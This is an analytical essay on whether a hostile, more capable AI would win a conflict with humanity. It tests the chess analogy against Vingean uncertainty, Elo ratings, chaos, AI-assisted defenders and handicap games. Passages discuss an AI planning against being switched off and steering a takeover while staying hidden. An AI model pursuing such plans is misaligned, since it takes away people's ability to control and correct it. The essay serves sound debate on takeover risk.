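Burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for decisions. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths. The juries heard somewhat different evidence, but they also applied different standards. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt because imprisoning an innocent person is so bad, while a civil jury in a case about money usually needs only to find the claim more likely than not.

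For a precaution against takeover, the threshold depends on what the precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent. If a takeover has probability *p* and would do harm *L*, and a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk, then it is worthwhile on average when:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a takeover would be 100 times as bad as having to take the precaution, and the precaution would halve the risk. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability of a takeover is above 2%, so people could reasonably take it while being nearly certain that no takeover will happen, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

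Whether N matters to the decision depends on how close people's estimates of the probability of takeover are to the threshold. If there is a 5% chance that a hostile and more capable AI will exist, someone who puts S at 49% should put takeover at no more than about 2.4%, and someone who puts S at 17% should put it at no more than about 0.8%. Only the first estimate could exceed the 2% threshold. If the precaution cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.2% and both estimates might exceed it. If it cost five times as much, the threshold would be 10% and neither would.

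Cowen's position is easier to understand in these terms than as a claim that everything will be fine. He expects AI to cause a lot of disruption, and he has funded some AI safety research, which is fairly cheap. He opposes halting AI, which he thinks would be very harmful. His reasons are that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does, that AI could help with other threats to humanity, and that a pause might let China take the lead. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that worriers are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is "far from certain". The uncertainty alone is a poor objection, since people take precautions against unlikely dangers all the time, but the lost freedom is a better one because it belongs in *C*.

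If *L* is the death of everyone on Earth, the threshold may seem so close to zero that any possibility of takeover would justify any precaution. Danaher objected to this sort of reasoning when he complained of an absurdly low standard. The reasoning fails if the precaution might also lead to a catastrophe, for example by delaying an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. Then *C* may be enormous too, and nobody can decide whether to take the precaution without estimating how likely each disaster is.

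## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

People who think takeover likely often use a comparison to chess to answer the objection that nobody has explained how it would happen. An amateur will lose to a top chess program, though nobody can say beforehand which moves will beat them. They argue that people should likewise expect to lose a conflict with a more capable AI, even if nobody can describe how. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this reply in a six-minute talk in 2023 (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He said he couldn't predict how such a conflict would go for the same reason that he couldn't predict how a listener would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If he knew where Stockfish would move, he could play that well himself. But he could predict who would win. When the host asked how an AI might get from the internet to real-world resources,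 he began his answer with the same comparison.

The reply combines two claims. If nobody can foresee the moves, the lack of a known mechanism is only weak evidence against takeover. The claim that the stronger side will win needs separate support.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky had worked out the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He doesn't know what moves the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov would make, so he asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a highly intelligent player. He imagines Kasparov facing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for both, the best one he could find.

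His belief that Kasparov is better shows up only in his forecast of the result. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, but he cannot say which. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to a win. The forecast is testable because Mr. G might win or draw.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a different route. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. He doesn't need to know where the drive starts, whereas astronomers usually predict where a planet will be by calculating forward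 from where everything is now.

The drive is an easier case than the chess game because nobody is trying to stop the car. Kasparov has to reach his goal against an opponent who resists, and so would a hostile AI.

### Miles's version

Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, has argued that the details of a conflict with a superior AI do not matter. According to *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by titotal, a blogger who plays chess as a hobby, Miles compared humanity to an amateur playing a grandmaster and said that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal disagrees, because a superior player who starts with too few pieces can lose.

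Miles said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021) that he was "guaranteed to lose" at the board game Go to DeepMind's program AlphaGo, but that he would lose only a game. People can switch off a program like that if it does something they don't want. If an AI could reason about the whole world, switching it off would be like a move in the game, and the AI could plan against it. Miles also said he was always reluctant to give examples of what such an AI would do, because it probably wouldn't do what he named. He was discussing how an AI might pursue a badly specified goal, such as increasing a company's bank balance, but the same reluctance makes sense for a conflict.

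He was more specific in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a 2025 interview with Shapira. He expects AI systems to do more and more AI research with less and less human supervision, until few humans understand how the newest systems work. He said he didn't know what would happen after that, except that very capable systems that want something will probably get it. It is reasonable to stop giving details there, because events up to that point depend largely on companies, whose behaviour people can forecast in ordinary ways, but later events depend on the choices of systems cleverer than the forecaster.

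The details still matter for purposes other than predicting the winner. People who defend a power grid have to know which weaknesses to fix. Judging whether the comparison with a grandmaster is fair also requires looking at what the AI would have to do and what it could use to do it.

### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is brilliant, but also has to think of the character's brilliant ideas.

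Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, applies the same thought to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Written out in steps, the argument is:

- Suppose somebody could predict every move that Deep Blue would make.
- They could then make those moves themselves.
- So they would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
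- But they play less well than Deep Blue.
- Therefore, they cannot predict every move.

The principle applies only to games too complicated for perfect play, and only to people predicting without a machine. A reader of the entry objected that anyone could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work.

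Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being confident of their result. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program gets better, people become less sure what it will do and surer of the outcome. A club chess player facing an equal can guess many of the moves, but either player could win. Against a grandmaster, she guesses fewer moves correctly and is fairly sure she will lose. Against Deep Blue, she guesses even fewer and is almost certain she will lose. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it play better than they did, but they still knew its moves would be aimed at winning.

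### RandomBlue

Someone can be more certain of how a game will end than of the moves, even though the moves determine the end. Arbital explains why with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

Suppose the club player is playing Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, she writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. She might give a certain knight move 50%, a bishop move 30%, and split the remaining 20% among the others. RandomBlue picks each move at random using her probabilities, so here it would make the knight move half the time.

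She makes the same forecast of the next move for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

RandomBlue loses because her forecasts give some probability to bad moves that she cannot rule out. Suppose 10% of the probability in each forecast falls on serious mistakes. RandomBlue would then get through 40 moves without a serious mistake only about 1.5% of the time, while Deep Blue calculates well enough to avoid nearly all such mistakes in every game.

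Her forecasts can be well calibrated and still produce a terrible player. They are well calibrated if the things she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If Deep Blue always had 20 legal moves and she gave each of them 5%, she would be perfectly calibrated, because Deep Blue would play exactly one of the 20. But RandomBlue would then move at random.

An unexpected move also means something different depending on the opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked bad to her, she should expect to do worse than she had thought, because it has probably calculated something she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, she should expect to win sooner, because the randomly chosen move is probably bad.

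This is possible only because her computing power is limited. Her beliefs about Deep Blue contradict each other. For every possible game, she could in principle multiply her probabilities for the moves, then add up the results for all the games that Deep Blue wins. The total would be Deep Blue's chance of winning implied by her own forecasts, and it would be the same as RandomBlue's. She cannot do this sum because there are far more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe. Somebody with unlimited computing power could do it, and would have to remove the contradiction by working out which mistakes Deep Blue would avoid and giving those moves almost no probability. A RandomBlue that drew from the corrected forecasts would play as well as Deep Blue.

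If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains this as a difference in knowledge. The rules of chess determine everything about the game, but neither people nor Stockfish can work out all their consequences. A stronger player knows more of these consequences, so a weaker player who is surprised by one of their moves learns something new about chess itself.

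The club player cannot do the sum, so she has to choose which forecast to rely on. She is right to trust her forecast of the result more, because it is based on the many games that Deep Blue has won. She can forecast single moves only from her own understanding of the positions, which she knows is worse than Deep Blue's.

### The Elo formula

Chess players have a formula for turning past results into a forecast. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength that goes up when a player does better than expected and down when they do worse. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is:

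E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, or roughly three points out of four, the figure that the chess company Play Magnus gives. Each additional 400 points of rating lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

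titotal has a rating of about 1100 and gives an estimate of 3549 for Stockfish 14. The calculation is:

3549 − 1100 = 2449

2449 / 400 ≈ 6.12

10^6.12 ≈ 1.3 million

E ≈ 1 / 1.3 million

titotal calls this the chance of winning, but it is an expected score, and draws count towards it. One draw in roughly 660,000 games and no wins at all would give the same number.

The figure is not exact, but correcting it would not change the forecast that Stockfish will win. Such unequal players have not played enough games to test the formula, and titotal calls its estimates somewhat crude for very large differences. titotal guesses that the real chance is much lower, about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. The 1100 rating is also uncertain because it is converted from ratings on a chess website. In the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the essay's copy on the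 forum LessWrong, one reader doubted such conversions and suggested lower figures. A rating of 900 would give an expected score of about 1 in 4.2 million.

The formula predicts a winner without using any information about moves. It does need two ratings, which come from past games. Nobody can calculate the expected score of a hostile AI against humanity this way, because there are no past results to rate them on. Any ratings put into the formula would be guesses, and so would the score calculated from them.

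### What the prediction needs

To predict a result without predicting the steps, one needs:

- a known goal
- skill that the agent has shown in this domain
- enough room for skill to make a difference.

In chess, the rules set the goal. Yudkowsky would not be sure of reaching the airport if he thought the friend driving him might want him to miss the flight. Knowing that an AI is hostile reveals only part of its goal. There is reason to expect it to resist being stopped, but it might do so by hiding, without taking control of anything. Arbital points out that people can sometimes recognise competence without knowing its purpose. If they found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently. Similarly, energy, money and computers are useful for so many purposes that people can expect a capable AI to want them even if they don't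 know its final goal.

Skill is evidence of success only at tasks that require that skill. Stockfish's chess rating is no evidence that it could drive to the airport, and an excellent driver new to the city might get lost on the way. Assuming that an AI is "more capable" than people therefore grants it the skill it needs only if the phrase means better at the planning, persuasion and engineering that would decide a conflict with them. An AI that was better only at mathematics and programming could prove theorems that no mathematician can and still misjudge how a government would react to a threat.

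*AI can win a conflict against us*, an article from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that Miles started, makes the chess reply with the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen in place of Stockfish. It adds that the argument only matters if there is a large and complex space of strategies in which a cleverer player could find surprisingly good ones, and says the real world is complex enough. Some parts of the world leave less room for such strategies. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of energy production, where the physics is so constrained and well understood that people would probably have at least considered whatever a superintelligence built, even fusion plants or wireless power.

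Luck can also decide the winner when a contest is too short for skill to show. *Handling Your Superior Opponent*, an article of advice for backgammon players, says this is true of most tournament matches. If the better player wins 60% of single games, the weaker player has a 40% chance in a one-game match but only about a 2% chance of winning the majority of 101 games. A commenter on LessWrong applied this to takeover, arguing that no matter how clever someone is, they could hardly forecast the weather on a particular day next year better than anyone else, and that a struggle for world domination might be a single contest of that kind. That may be right if one unpredictable event would decide the struggle. But a long struggle would involve thousands of decisions, and skill matters more when a player can respond to bad luck than when they must place a single bet.

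### Noughts and crosses

The prediction that a far cleverer player will win, even if nobody can foresee its moves, fails in noughts and crosses because the game gives players so few options. A superintelligence will not beat an adult who knows the game. If the superintelligence starts in a corner, the adult takes the centre. If it then takes the opposite corner, the adult takes a side square, and from there each player only has to block the other's lines until the board is full. The superintelligence's moves are mostly predictable too, since it also has to block.

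One LessWrong commenter noted that above a fairly low threshold, more intelligence does not help at noughts and crosses, because there are no better moves to find. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains the difference from chess in terms of memory. A person who had memorised every possible game of chess could be certain that neither Carlsen nor Stockfish would beat them, assuming that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe. Nobody could memorise that many games, but memorising every game of noughts and crosses is feasible.

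If a superintelligence and a ten-year-old both played noughts and crosses perfectly, they would draw every game and end up with the same Elo rating, so the ratings would not mislead anyone. The mistake is to assume that the more intelligent player will get better results without checking whether the game allows it.

There may be a limit to how well chess can be played, too. Another commenter wrote that games between computers very often end in draws, and that some people think the best programs are close to being able to draw against a perfect player. If so, a superintelligence might be unable to beat Stockfish, although either would easily beat any human. The outcome of a conflict with AI therefore depends on how far people are from the best possible defence. One commenter guessed that humans in real life are like a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and keeps forgetting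 half the rules. Nobody has measured the gap, but people's defences are clearly not perfect, since companies keep finding serious flaws in their own software.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them accurately, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

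The argument is convincing if "predict them accurately" means predicting every decision, in every kind of situation and without help. But then it shows only that the person would get at least one decision wrong. Someone who correctly predicted 99 out of 100 of Stockfish's moves might still lose to it because of the one they got wrong.

Many single actions of a stronger agent are easy to predict. If Stockfish is in check and has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict that move. If its opponent leaves a queen unprotected for no reason, Stockfish will nearly always take it. Even dogs can tell when their owners are about to take them for a walk. If people defending against an AI know that it needs electricity, they can expect it to protect its supply, even if they cannot foresee how.

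It is also doubtful that someone who can make the same decisions as an agent must be as smart as that agent. A person who knows nothing about chess can usually predict Stockfish's moves by running a second copy with the same settings. And any adult can make the same decisions as a superintelligence in noughts and crosses. Arbital's version avoids both problems because it covers only complicated domains and people without machines. Yampolskiy's proof has no such limits, although he says that unpredictability is most pronounced in novel domains. He also suggests estimating how surprising an agent's decisions will be from how much more intelligent it is than the forecaster. That rule fails for noughts and crosses, where a bigger difference in intelligence doesn't make the decisions more surprising.

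Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He accepts that people can often predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, as Deep Blue's developers did. He also expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to share certain intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are.

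He quotes other writers who think much would remain predictable. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought economics would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, found it ridiculous to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, because the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities.

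Even where the proof works, it concerns only decisions, and gives no reason to think that a hostile AI would win.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Complete safety may well be impossible, but unpredictable steps are not enough to show it. Yudkowsky could not foresee any of the turns on the way to the airport, but that gave him no reason to think the ride was unsafe.

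## Where the comparison with chess fails

Critics say that some of the many differences between chess and a conflict with a hostile AI invalidate the comparison. A difference can weaken the claim that people could not foresee a more capable AI's moves without weakening the claim that people should expect to lose, or vice versa.

### Fixed rules and full information

Both players in a chess game see the whole board and know every rule, and nothing happens by chance, so a player who calculates better can use all of that ability to find better moves. In a war or a business, people act on partial information, and thinking more cannot give them facts that nobody has observed.

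A reader of the LessWrong essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* made this objection about the board game Go, writing that computers mastered it because it is "a completely defined game with perfect information". In the reader's invented medical example, published research puts the chance that spinach causes some illness between 30% and 70%. A superintelligence that read everything and matched shopping receipts to medical records might narrow the range to 56–68%, but it would have to make new measurements to narrow it further.

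Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayes' rule. How well an AI predicts depends on how accurately and quickly it calculates, on its prior, and on its data. By rewriting its code, it can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior intelligently without data, which has to come from outside. Benthall was arguing that an AI could not make itself vastly more intelligent by rewriting its code, but an AI planning a takeover would face the same limits.

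Any difficulty an AI had in predicting the physical world would also affect its opponents. A LessWrong reader argued that an AI needs to beat only humans, not physics. It may also not need to predict everything. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, often cannot predict from a position which of two human professionals will win, yet it plays Go better than either of them.

Contrary to the critics, Yudkowsky argued in a comment on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in complicated and poorly understood domains than in chess. At one extreme is noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program. At the other extreme, he imagines present-day Russia attacking all of eleventh-century Earth with tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons. He places chess much closer to noughts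 and crosses.

Nobody in the eleventh century could have listed tanks among the possible dangers, because nobody knew the chemistry and engineering behind them. A beginner at chess, by contrast, knows every rule that a grandmaster knows. The example is therefore good support for the claim that people could not foresee the moves, but weaker support for the claim that they would lose. Another reader objected that Russia would win because of its economy and infrastructure, and that 200 people with only modern knowledge might not conquer anyone. The reader also thought that extra intelligence might stop helping sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one.

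A chess program also must choose from a list of legal moves, while a conflict has no such list. One reader of the pinball essay thought of nine ways to get a high score without playing well, such as paying a professional, dragging the ball with a magnet, or gluing a false number over the display. People can go outside the rules too, for example by cutting off the electricity, so this freedom helps whichever side uses it better.

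### People would have AI tools too

An amateur who plays Stockfish plays alone. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that people in a conflict with an AI would not. The two computer scientists published their argument in 2022, and its main steps are:

- The contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI with short-term goals.
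- AI has a large advantage over people in short-term work, but a small one in long-term planning.
- People can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that have only short-term goals.
- Therefore, a hostile AI with long-term goals would not have an overwhelming advantage.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to a piece of work that somebody can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a computer program or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation or taking over the world, requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried it. They accept for the sake of argument that AIs with long-term goals will exist, but say that people would lose control only if these were the only powerful AIs in several key fields.

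Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence adds little to long-term planning. Their first example is weather forecasting. Large computer models do much better than simple rules when forecasting a few days ahead, but this advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further into the future and eventually disappears. Barak and Edelman expect the same in politics and business, where many unpredictable people affect one another.

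Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors had scored higher, at 1.2, though the chief executives earned three times as much. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

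The same table contains some evidence against them. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 above average, and heads of companies with 25 to 249 employees 0.6. Scores therefore rose with company size, as one would expect if ability helped with bigger jobs. And since all these men were within the normal human range, their careers are little guide to how a mind far outside it would fare.

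The premise that short-term AI would be nearly as useful rests partly on an idea from computer science, that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. Similarly, an AI might discover something and explain it to people, who then decide what to do. Barak and Edelman add that it is hard to train an AI on long tasks by rewarding it only at the end. If each step had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. They wrote before developers widely used rewards to train language models for longer tasks, so this argument is weaker now. Such tasks are still much shorter than a plan that takes years, however.

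Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument with two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain customers, which the human can understand and evaluate. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only an enormous tree of moves and replies could justify. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such "three-dimensional chess" would work in a world with so much chance.

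One reader of the essay observed that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no long-term strategy does. Another disputed their division of jobs into short-term and long-term, since scientists can pursue a programme for decades while politicians think about the next election. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

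The history of chess raises another problem, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. *AI is not normal technology* draws a parallel between this history and how the views of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor may age. They too compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people alone.

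In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that someone who can multiply quickly in their head will do so more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Fast mental arithmetic helps with buying groceries but hardly matters for a large financial decision, where there is time to fetch the calculator. She infers that an AI acting alone might have a substantial advantage over people with tools when events move fast, but only a small one in large, slow projects such as advanced science.

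A hostile AI counts as more capable than its opponents only if it surpasses what they can do with their own AI tools. Barak and Edelman's arguments therefore give reasons to doubt that any AI would meet this condition, but they don't show that people could beat an AI that did.

### Chaos on a pinball table

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until nobody can predict what will happen. Heninger (2023), also writing for AI Impacts, calculated how soon this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

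Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths that are a tiny distance *db* apart. Let *R* be the disk's radius, *L* the smallest gap between disks, and *b* the distance by which a ball's path misses the disk's centre. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from the line of its approach, where:

b = R sin θ

The angles at which the two balls strike therefore differ by a small amount dθ, where:

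db = R cos θ × dθ

A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the directions of the two balls now differ by 2 dθ. They travel at least *L* before they reach another disk, and by then the distance between them is at least:

2L × dθ = 2L / (R cos θ) × db

Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least 2L/R times the original distance. Heninger uses a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, which makes 2L/R equal to 5. The uncertainty about where the ball is thus grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is:

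10^−10 m × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 m = 2.4 cm

That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball might hit the middle of the disk while the other missed the disk. Quantum mechanics prevents more precise aim from getting far past this limit. Even before that, better equipment helps little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path could be predicted for only four bounces, and a launcher a million times more accurate would add only eight more.

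*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses limits of this kind to question the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies them to stories in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a long chain of events that ends in disaster. If human brains are partly chaotic, no intelligence could plan such a chain reliably.

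A player who can correct the ball's course does not need to predict 12 bounces ahead. Suppose someone could measure and adjust the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce. Using Heninger's figure of a fivefold increase per bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before each correction, even after a thousand bounces. Engineers control chaotic systems in this way. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, and the control systems that hold it in place react very quickly but are not very intelligent.

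Heninger concedes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. One reader quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argued that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable.

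*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaotic systems were common enough to make planning hopeless, people could not plan either. To show that chaos protects people from a superintelligence, one would have to show that people have already found nearly everything predictable in the world, which the progress of science makes hard to believe.

However, steering requires an AI to see the results of each action and be able to act again, and every correction gives people another chance to notice the AI. An AI that had to stay hidden, or that would get only one attempt, could use feedback much less than a pinball player can. Chaos is therefore a good objection to takeover by one long, precise chain of events, but a poor one to takeover by an AI that can keep adjusting its plan.

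### Superhuman play that experts can follow

People might find a superintelligence's plans less mysterious than the comparison with chess suggests, because chess programs are not very mysterious. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) bases this argument on AlphaZero, which learned chess in less than a day by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and beat Stockfish, then the leading program.

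AlphaZero arrived at openings that people had long been playing. It did not find winning tricks that had escaped them for centuries, though one might have expected it to. Researchers who examined its neural network found quantities resembling human concepts, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, alongside many they could not interpret. Experts can give reasons for and against most of its moves, and many of the puzzling ones make sense to them after they play out a few continuations. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and it could lose to a grandmaster if it started with too few pieces.

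AlphaZero changed human chess only slightly. Players learned to push the pawn on the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict an opponent. By one measure, accuracy in world championship games did not jump in the 2000s or 2010s, when players could learn from strong programs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* concludes that superhuman programs do what good human players do, only more effectively and consistently. It predicts that a superintelligence asked to improve paperclip production would give similarly familiar advice, such as buying good equipment and putting factories near their materials.

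Go looked different from chess. A reader of the excerpt published as *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* pointed out that the best Go programs play openings that experts in 2015 thought were bad, including early invasions of the corners, and that human players have since adopted them. The reader suggested comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go, because strategy becomes richer and the best play more surprising with each game. If the trend continues, the real world should hold bigger surprises than Go. Three games are thin evidence for a trend, but they show that chess alone is a poor guide.

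The same reader noted that people have beaten top Go programs in even games by training another program to find a weakness and then copying that program's style of play. This gives some support to Barak and Edelman, since people with an AI tool defeated an opponent that would otherwise have beaten them easily.

Understanding a move after seeing it is also easier than predicting it. Barak and Edelman write that experts often cannot tell why AlphaZero makes a particular move, but understand its purpose by the end of the game. That is too late to help the player who has lost. But if an expert would at least have considered most of AlphaZero's moves, people can foresee the *kinds* of moves it will make and prepare for them.

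### Nobody has measured skill at gaining power

Since no AI has a rating for taking control of countries, people who expect a superintelligence to win assume that intelligence brings power. Grace doubts that it brings as much power as they think.

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that many people have accumulated and from the banks, phones and trade that let them work together. So Grace would not expect an AI that is only somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

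The most intelligent people don't run the world. Grace cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and remarks that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. Grace also notes that in chess, at least, the gap between the best and worst human players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. This is a reply to the objection that people are too alike in intelligence for its effects to show.

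These are good reasons not to expect one slightly superhuman AI to take over quickly, but they apply less to a large group of AIs. If people became powerful by sharing knowledge and working together, AIs that did both better might become more powerful still. Grace guesses that they would. She writes that AI systems whose combined ability only slightly exceeded von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She considers the danger a reasonable concern, but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

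People also find it hard to judge how much better than them somebody else could be. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025) is a story about Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who believes that he belongs to the "top tier". When an International Master called Mr. Assi visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. A young woman named Tessa looks up the numbers and tells Humman that Assi's title requires a rating of at least 2400, so he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance.

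Humman attributes his loss to luck, because he saw no danger until Assi took his last rook. He never realises that Assi was holding back to make the game last. He admits that Assi plays faster, which anyone can see, but not that Assi's moves are better. He knows the rules and the standard tactics, and cannot imagine what else there is to learn. For the same reason, he later insists that nothing could be more intelligent than a human.

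Humman also objects that a single number cannot describe a chess player. Tessa answers that it doesn't have to. Ratings work because results are mostly consistent: if Ann usually beats Bill and Bill usually beats Carol, then Ann will usually beat Carol.

Some readers of the story complained that Humman was a caricature, and one thought a leading player in a town with a thriving chess club would know more about the game. Humman still illustrates a real mistake, the argument from incredulity.

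But Tessa can correct him only because Assi has a chess rating, and struggles for power may not have results consistent enough to produce ratings. A company may beat its rivals and then lose to a regulator who could never have run a company. The story gives a reason not to assume that humans are near the top of the scale, but it doesn't show how far above them a superintelligence would be at gaining power, or whether there is a single scale.

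### Which claim each difference weakens

Only the fact that people can understand AlphaZero's play counts against the claim that they could not foresee the moves. If a superintelligence used mostly familiar methods, people would be more likely to have thought of a workable mechanism, and their failure to describe one would be stronger evidence against takeover. How much stronger depends on whether the world is more like chess or Go.

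Hidden information and unknown rules make the AI's moves harder to foresee, but they also make the result less certain, because the AI may lack facts it needs. Chaos similarly rules out some plans that depend on long-range prediction, but it doesn't help people guess which of the remaining plans an AI would choose.

Barak and Edelman's argument about tools and Grace's doubts about intelligence weaken only the confidence that the AI would win. Someone who accepts both can still agree that the lack of a specified mechanism for takeover is weak evidence against it, but they should be much less sure that the AI would win than that Stockfish would beat an amateur.

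## Handicap chess: how much disadvantage skill can overcome

Players in an ordinary chess game start with the same pieces, but an AI attempting a takeover would start with far less than its opponents. It would have no army, land or legal rights, and people would own the computers it ran on. Beating an amateur in an even game is therefore the wrong test of whether skill could overcome that disadvantage.

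Chess players traditionally balance a game by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting without a piece, such as the queen. If a superhuman program gives larger and larger odds, people can find out how much material makes up for the difference in skill.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, who had a rating of about 1100, tried this in 2023 in response to Miles's claim that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent.

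titotal won nine games out of ten against full-strength Stockfish 14 when it started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one, a success rate of 2%. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

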